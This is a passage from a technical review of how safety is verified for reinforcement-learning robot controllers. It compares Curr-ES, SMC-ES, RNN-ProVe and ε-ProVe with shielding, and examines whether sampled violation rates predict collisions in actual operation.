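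The test allows the simulated humanoid to fail in up to 1% of scenarios, so the guarantee is weaker than Curcio, Mancini and Tronci's statement that it "never falls regardless of its initial state". The test is still demanding by the standards of ordinary reinforcement learning. Only six of 25 publicly available policies for four walking and running tasks passed the safety part.

Training took far more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning. Training the humanoid took almost 17 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, or an estimated 10,900 hours on a single core, while the ordinary methods took 5 to 20 hours with one graphics processor. Neither paper reports testing time separately, but it is probably a small part of the total, because each training step already runs many altered networks through several scenarios.

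### Larger safe regions and hardware tests

Curr-ES enlarged the volume of the original safe region by a factor of 6.14 for the cart and pole, which has four state variables, and 224 for the quadrotor, which has twelve. Despite the different factors, both increases are equivalent to making every axis of the ellipsoid about 57% longer.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of guarantee, because the original regions come from a mathematical calculation and the enlarged ones from a statistical test. The linear controller may be safe well outside its certified region, but the paper gives no sampled violation rate for that controller. The ratios therefore don't show how much of the improvement comes from the neural policy.

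The other policies in the comparison used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, or one of three variants designed to improve safety. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each policy broke a safety limit.

| Method | Cart and pole, original region | Cart and pole, enlarged | Quadrotor, original region | Quadrotor, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curr-ES | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
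| SAC | 13.66 | 20.20 | 8.58 | 18.69 |
| SAC with Lyapunov reward | 2.57 | 7.20 | 5.26 | 14.95 |
| SAC with Lagrangian constraints | 2.55 | 7.06 | 47.62 | 54.05 |
| SAC added to the linear controller | 4.97 | 8.35 | 14.60 | 40.65 |

These differences are much too large to be sampling errors, but the methods had unequal computing resources. Training the SAC policies for one million steps took about 4 hours for the cart and pole and 10 hours for the quadrotor on a single processor core. Curr-ES took 2.5 and 14.3 hours on up to 1,000 cores. The experiment shows that the whole procedure works, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of the statistical test.

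The separate test on the original quadrotor region matters because that region fills only 0.45% of the enlarged one. A policy could fail everywhere in the original region and still stay within the 1% limit, and a test of 1,000 scenarios from the enlarged region would include only about four or five from the original. The 0% failure rate in the separate test makes such a failure very unlikely.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo compared the linear controller with two versions of Curr-ES on real hardware. One version had trained with random noise in its observations and actions. They left out the SAC policies because none had passed the statistical test. In undisturbed trials with the cart and pole, the version trained with noise settled within 58 to 85 control steps, or less than two seconds, while the linear controller took at least 953 steps. With a strong fan blowing, the noise-trained version still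 settled within 86 steps. It also flew the quadrotor most smoothly and accurately, whereas the linear controller failed in the fan's wind.

The version trained without noise had passed the same statistical test but did worse on hardware. On the cart and pole it took between 699 and 1,000 steps to settle. In one trial with the fan it hadn't settled after 1,000 steps, while the linear controller settled in 118. Training with noise therefore seems to have mattered more for fast recovery than passing the test did.

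Policies from the first stage of training had already passed the test for the original region, but the pole-balancing policy trained without noise couldn't balance the real pole, and neither quadrotor policy completed its route in a more realistic simulator. The paper concludes that a larger verified region is essential for transfer to real hardware. But the final policies had also trained for longer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the larger region from that of the extra training.

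### Whether the confidence level accounts for repeated tests

A formal proof remains valid however many earlier policies failed verification, but each new statistical test gives another policy a chance to pass by luck. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci apply the guarantee for a single test to whichever policy eventually passes. Curr-ES uses new scenarios for each test, which prevents old samples from biasing the result, and its paper limits the guarantee to the final policy. Neither method corrects for the number of attempts.

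The effect can be large if each test uses the minimum sample of 459. After 30 tests of policies that all fail in slightly more than 1% of scenarios, the chance that at least one has passed is about 26%. Passing by luck matters more when the program enlarges the region, because it stretches each axis until policies stop passing. The last successful stretch is therefore likely to be a borderline case.

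In practice, SMC-ES has a considerable safety margin because passing a test takes "well over 1000" scenarios without a failure. A policy that fails in 1% of scenarios would pass a 1,000-scenario test about 0.004% of the time. By the union bound, a training run could include about 230 such tests and still have 99% confidence overall. Curr-ES uses the same kind of test and may have a similar margin, but its paper doesn't give the number of scenarios per test or the total number of tests.

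An explicit correction would take little extra work. Requiring 917 clean scenarios per test instead of 459 would keep the overall confidence at 99% for up to 100 tests. A single final test on 459 new scenarios would also be enough, as long as a failure ended the process instead of starting another round of training and testing.

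## Whether violation rates predict unsafe behaviour in operation

### Volume and visit frequency

A violation rate gives every input in the region the same weight, whether a verifier computes it exactly or a program estimates it from uniform samples. When the policy runs, some of those inputs arise thousands of times and others never do. A statistical test that runs whole episodes accounts for this difference because it counts each situation as often as it arises. Drawing more uniform samples doesn't account for it, because that only brings the estimate closer to the exact rate.

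Let q be the share of a robot's visits to the region on which it breaks the rule. Let the visit density at an input be how often the robot comes near it, relative to a robot that visits the whole region uniformly. Then

q = p × (average visit density over the unsafe part).

If the average is 1, the violation rate p predicts the robot's behaviour exactly. If the robot never reaches the unsafe part, q is zero no matter how large p is.

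A small unsafe part of the rule's region can also cause frequent violations in operation. The hypothetical network that drives into an obstacle only when the front reading is above 0.049 and the goal-distance coordinate is above 0.9 has a violation rate of 0.1%. But a robot approaching an obstacle enters the rule's region at a reading of 0.05, so if it moves in small steps and the goal is distant, it would pass through the unsafe band and break the rule on every approach.

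Many inputs in the region are also physically impossible or nearly so. The obstacle rule lets the other ten distance readings vary independently, but in a real room neighbouring beams often hit the same wall. Suppose the eleven beams are evenly spread over 180 degrees and the robot faces a long flat wall at a front reading of 0.05. The next four beams on each side must then read about 0.053, 0.062, 0.085 and 0.16. A uniformly drawn input has a 0.1⁸ chance, or one in 100 million, of coming within 0.05 of all eight values. A sample of 10,000 inputs would almost certainly contain none resembling a flat wall. Most of the inputs would be jagged patterns that hardly any room could produce.

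Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, justify covering all these patterns anyway on the grounds that a robot without a map could encounter any possible sensor reading. This is a good argument for a yes/no proof, because a property that holds for every input also holds for the ones the robot meets. It doesn't apply to a violation rate such as 5%, because the violations could all occur on inputs the robot never sees or on inputs it sees every day.

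A study of 780 robot navigation policies shows that a verifier can find faults that matter on a real robot. All the policies had succeeded in at least 96% of training episodes, but physical tests confirmed that the ones the verifier had flagged were flawed. However, the verifier checked for specific failures, such as driving into an obstacle when another direction was free. The study didn't test whether a higher violation rate means more collisions.

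Corsi and colleagues introduced the violation rate in 2020 and warned that it isn't the true probability of a violation in typical operation, because the inputs in a region aren't equally likely to appear. They added that it usually gives an upper or lower bound on that probability, without saying which. Two 2021 papers from the same research group call it an upper bound, but the network with a rate of 0.1% shows that this isn't always true.

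### Observations of trained policies

In one of those papers, *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated surgical arm to grasp fat tissue over a kidney and lift it to expose a tumour. Eleven safety properties required the instrument to stay inside a safe workspace. A policy trained with a collision penalty had a mean violation rate of 3.07%, compared with 27.02% for one trained without it. Nearly three quarters of the safer policy's total came from one property, a limit on movement towards the spine, which it violated on 24.4% of the region.

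The researchers ran the safer policy for 1,000 episodes and compared the states it visited with a map of its unsafe states. They report that it rarely visited states that cause a violation. The unsafe states were mostly those where the instrument's vertical coordinate was low and the target was far away, while in the visited states these two quantities had a roughly linear relationship.

This is weak evidence that a policy can avoid its own unsafe inputs. The comparison is a pair of two-dimensional plots with the remaining inputs sampled, and the paper gives no count of visits to unsafe states. The comparison also leaves out the policy with the 27.02% violation rate, so we can't tell from it whether a higher rate leads to more unsafe visits.

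The policy's inputs suggest a further problem, because they include the instrument's position, the target's position and the distance between the two. The positions determine the distance, but a box-shaped region lets all three vary independently. Inputs with the correct distance therefore have zero volume within the box, and the violation rate depends entirely on inputs that can't occur. If the network's decisions change smoothly, the rate may still indicate how it behaves on nearby inputs that can occur, but this isn't guaranteed.

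The other 2021 paper, Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli's *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation*, trained a simulated drone boat to reach targets among obstacles on moving water. The best algorithms reached their targets about 95% of the time. For each algorithm, the researchers took the most successful policies from the three best training runs and measured their violation rates. On the rule about an obstacle to the left, one algorithm's policies had average violation rates of 9.3%, 5.3% and 0.0% in the three runs. The researchers concluded that violation and success rates aren't necessarily related.

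The result is a good reason not to substitute success rates for a safety check, but it is weaker evidence on whether violation rates predict collisions. All the policies were chosen for their high success rates, so there is little variation in success for the violation rate to explain. A crash ends an episode, so crashes can't have been common in any of these runs, even those with a 9.3% violation rate. The paper doesn't give separate crash counts for the policies it verified.

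The 2023 experiments with the wheeled robot allow a more direct comparison, because Marchesini and colleagues measured both verified violation rates and collisions in an unseen room. Apart from a tie, the four training methods rank in the same order on both measures, whether the verified rates come from training with fixed or moving obstacles. The sizes of the differences match less closely. With fixed obstacles, the highest sum of verified rates is only 12% above the lowest, while the highest collision cost is almost three times the lowest. Four methods are also too few to establish a pattern.

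The paper also reports the violation measure recorded while the robots drove in the unseen room. For every method, it was within 25% of the collision cost. This measure grows only when the robot is in a risky situation, so it also reflects how often the robot gets into one. But the agreement may be partly automatic, because the program creates a new property around each collision.

In the CROP experiments, policies trained with written rules had lower verified violation rates than those trained with a collision penalty, but a far higher collision cost. A violation rate can predict collisions only if the rules cover the situations in which the robot collides.

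*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids impossible inputs by verifying the policy around states it has visited. For each state, the method computes guaranteed limits on the robot's actions under a small amount of sensor noise and checks whether those actions keep the robot a safe distance from obstacles. The safety rate is the share of visited states that pass.

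All seven training methods tested had a lower safety rate in episodes that ended in a collision than in successful ones. For TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the rate was 85.2% in collision episodes and 98.9% in successful ones. Some difference is expected, because an episode that ends in a collision must include states close to an obstacle.

Comparing the methods is a better test of whether safety rates predict collisions. Methods with higher overall safety rates generally had fewer collisions, with a rank correlation of about 0.74. The main exception was TD3, which had the second-highest safety rate (98.4%) but collided in 15% of episodes. So even a safety rate based on visited states can be a poor predictor of how often an individual policy collides.

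### Sampling only reachable memory states

Impossible inputs are a particular problem for recurrent policies, which carry a list of numbers from one step to the next as memory. Only some combinations of these numbers can arise from a real history, so sampling them uniformly tests the policy on combinations that cannot occur in operation.

RNN-ProVe, introduced in May 2026 in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, filters out these combinations:

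1. During training, the program records each environment state together with the policy's memory at that moment.
2. It trains a second network, the filter, to judge whether a given memory could occur in a given state.
3. To check a state, it draws random memories and keeps only those the filter accepts.
4. It runs the policy on each accepted memory with the observation for that state and calculates the share of unsafe actions.

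The paper tested navigation policies on grids where the player sees only the neighbouring squares. The filter accepted between 11% and 13% of a million random memories. The table compares the resulting violation rates with those from unfiltered sampling and from a much slower method that computes the volume exactly.

| Grid | Unfiltered sampling | RNN-ProVe | Exact volume | Stated error of RNN-ProVe |
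|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.44% | 1.0 points |
| 8 × 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% | 13.01% | 1.05 points |
| 16 × 16 | 4.94% | 0.79% | timed out | 2.61 points |

Unfiltered sampling overestimated the rate by a factor of 17 on the smallest grid but only 1.6 on the middle one, so no single correction factor would work on both. It also made the 4 × 4 policies look worst, although the 8 × 8 policies had a far higher rate over reachable memories. RNN-ProVe took less than 0.03 seconds in each case, while the exact method took almost four minutes on the smallest grid and more than 17 minutes on the next.

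The agreement on the 4 × 4 grid is the strongest evidence for the filter, because the exact figure uses the true set of reachable memories. On the 8 × 8 grid, the exact method used the same learned filter as RNN-ProVe, so the close match confirms that the sampling is accurate but can't reveal a mistake in the filter.

The guarantee adds three errors together:

ε = ê + ε₁ + ε₂.

Here ê is the filter's error rate on held-out data, ε₁ allows for chance in measuring ê, and ε₂ allows for chance in sampling the policy's actions. Larger samples shrink ε₁ and ε₂ but not ê. On the 16 × 16 grid, ê was 1.64%, so the total error could not fall below 1.64 percentage points without a better filter. The estimated violation rate was 0.79%, less than half of that, so it was consistent with a true rate of either zero or 2%.

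The real error could be even larger. The theorem measures error as a share of all memories, reachable or not, while RNN-ProVe reports violations as a share of accepted memories only. If the filter misclassifies 1.64% of all memories and accepts 12.7% of them, its errors could shift the reported rate by up to 1.64/12.7, or about 13 percentage points. The same calculation gives only 0.24 points for the 4 × 4 grid, where the filter was much more accurate. The guarantee also assumes that the filter is as accurate on random memories as on the held-out data, which came from training.

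RNN-ProVe gives equal weight to all the memories it accepts as reachable, even though some may rarely occur in operation, so its result still isn't the frequency of unsafe actions in use. It would also be harder to use inside a training loop, because a weight update can change the memory that a given history produces, and the filter would then need new data.

### A bound from the highest visit density

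*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) links volume to behaviour with a bound. The robots use a large model to interpret images and instructions, and a small network to choose the action. The small network's inputs are the safety sensor readings and a short numerical summary from the large model. ε-ProVe checks only the small network. When an input falls outside the boxes that ε-ProVe labels safe, a program called a shield replaces any unsafe action while the robot is running.

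Let D be the highest visit density anywhere in the input space. The robot can't visit any part of the unsafe set more than D times as often as its volume suggests, so the share of steps with a violation is at most

p × D.

For example, if 1% of the input space is unsafe and the robot visits some inputs up to D = 50 times more densely than uniform sampling would, violations could occur on up to 0.01 × 50 = 50% of steps. The rate reaches 50% if the robot visits the whole unsafe part at the highest density. If D is 100 or more, the bound reaches 100% and gives no information.

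In practice, D is likely to be very large. The average density over the whole space is 1, so if the robot's visits fill only a fraction f of the space, D must be at least 1/f. The network for one of the indoor policies has 23 inputs. If the robot used only half the range of each, its visits would fill at most 2⁻²³ of the space, and D would be at least 8 million. Some of the inputs encode which of three targets the robot should reach. If they take only three combinations of values, there is no finite density and the bound doesn't apply.

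The paper gives no value for D, but its experiments show that volume and behaviour can be weakly related. The table lists the share of the input space outside the boxes labelled safe, the share of steps on which the shield changed the action, and the share of episodes with a violation when the shield was off.

| Policy | Outside the safe boxes | Actions changed by the shield | Unsafe episodes without the shield |
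|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional playground | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.0% |
| Indoor, custom model | 21.1% | 0.12% | 1.3% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 8.8% | 1.13% | 2.7% |
| Outdoor | 17.3% | 0.74% | 1.6% |

The two indoor policies are the most comparable because they controlled the same simulated robot under the same five rules. The one based on SmolVLA, an off-the-shelf robot control model, had less than half as much volume outside the safe boxes as the other. But the shield changed its actions about nine times as often, and without the shield it had twice as many unsafe episodes. A developer who chose the policy with less volume outside the boxes would therefore have picked the one that behaved less safely. This volume isn't a violation rate, though, since it includes safe inputs that ε-ProVe couldn't classify.

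Corsi and colleagues also tested a version of the indoor policy on a physical robot. The boxes labelled safe left out 22.9% of the input space, and the shield was active on 7.8% of steps over 18 episodes. The robot had no collisions when the shield was in use, while 27.8% of episodes ended in a collision without it. The paper describes the 7.8% as consistent with the 22.9%, but almost any figure would be consistent without a value for D. The hardware results are good evidence that the shield works, but they don't show that volume predicts how often the robot needs it.

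### Sampling visited inputs or the whole region

The most direct way to estimate q is to record the inputs a robot meets inside the region and check its decision on each. This excludes impossible inputs and weights situations by how often they occur. But successive inputs are nearly identical, so 10,000 steps from a few episodes contain much less information than 10,000 independent samples. Hoeffding's inequality would apply to one randomly chosen visit from each of many independent episodes, though this gives short and long encounters equal weight. A cautious policy may also enter the region so rarely that it provides little data.

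Recorded inputs go out of date when the policy changes because, as Marzari and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey, a policy shapes the states it encounters. In the 2020 navigation experiments, for instance, policies began to pass closer to obstacles late in training. Inputs recorded before then would have contained few of the close encounters that mattered afterwards. PPO already collects new episodes for every update, so a trainer could check recent inputs without extra simulation. But these inputs would not cover situations that the current policy avoids and a later one might enter.

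A new environment causes a similar problem. Suppose a robot breaks the rule on 0.1% of its visits to the region in one building. If no input is more than 20 times as common in a second building as in the first, the rate there is at most 2%, by the same reasoning as for the visit-density bound. This limit doesn't apply if the second building has situations that never arose in the first, such as narrow corridors. The robot could break the rule in every corridor, and the first building's records would contain no sign of it.

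Uniform samples can expose some of these untested situations, but they are unlikely to hit any particular one, as the flat wall example shows. The violation rate depends only on the network and the rule, which makes it useful for comparing versions of a network against a fixed standard. But it also stays the same when the robot moves to a new building, even if that building is more dangerous.

It therefore makes sense to measure the violation rate both over the whole region and over visited inputs, and to keep the results separate. If the rate is high over the whole region but low over visited inputs, the policy commits few violations only because its surroundings rarely produce the inputs on which it fails, so it needs another test before it moves to a new building. If the rate is higher over visited inputs, the robot is already failing in common situations, and a low rate over the whole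 region doesn't show that it is safe.

Small boxes around visited states, as in CROP and the work of He and colleagues, are a useful compromise because they cover sensor noise and slight changes in position while staying close to inputs that occur in operation. They don't cover a building with a different layout. Complete simulated episodes have the same limitation, since two Curr-ES policies that Curcio and colleagues accepted with the same statistical test performed very differently on hardware.

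Even an accurate rate for single decisions can understate the risk over a whole task. If a robot makes an unsafe decision on 0.1% of steps, and these errors are independent, it will make at least one in about 39% of 500-step episodes. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower the 39%, and not every unsafe decision leads to a collision. To estimate the probability of a collision, an engineer has to run whole episodes in the environment where the robot will work, or in a simulator that reproduces it well.
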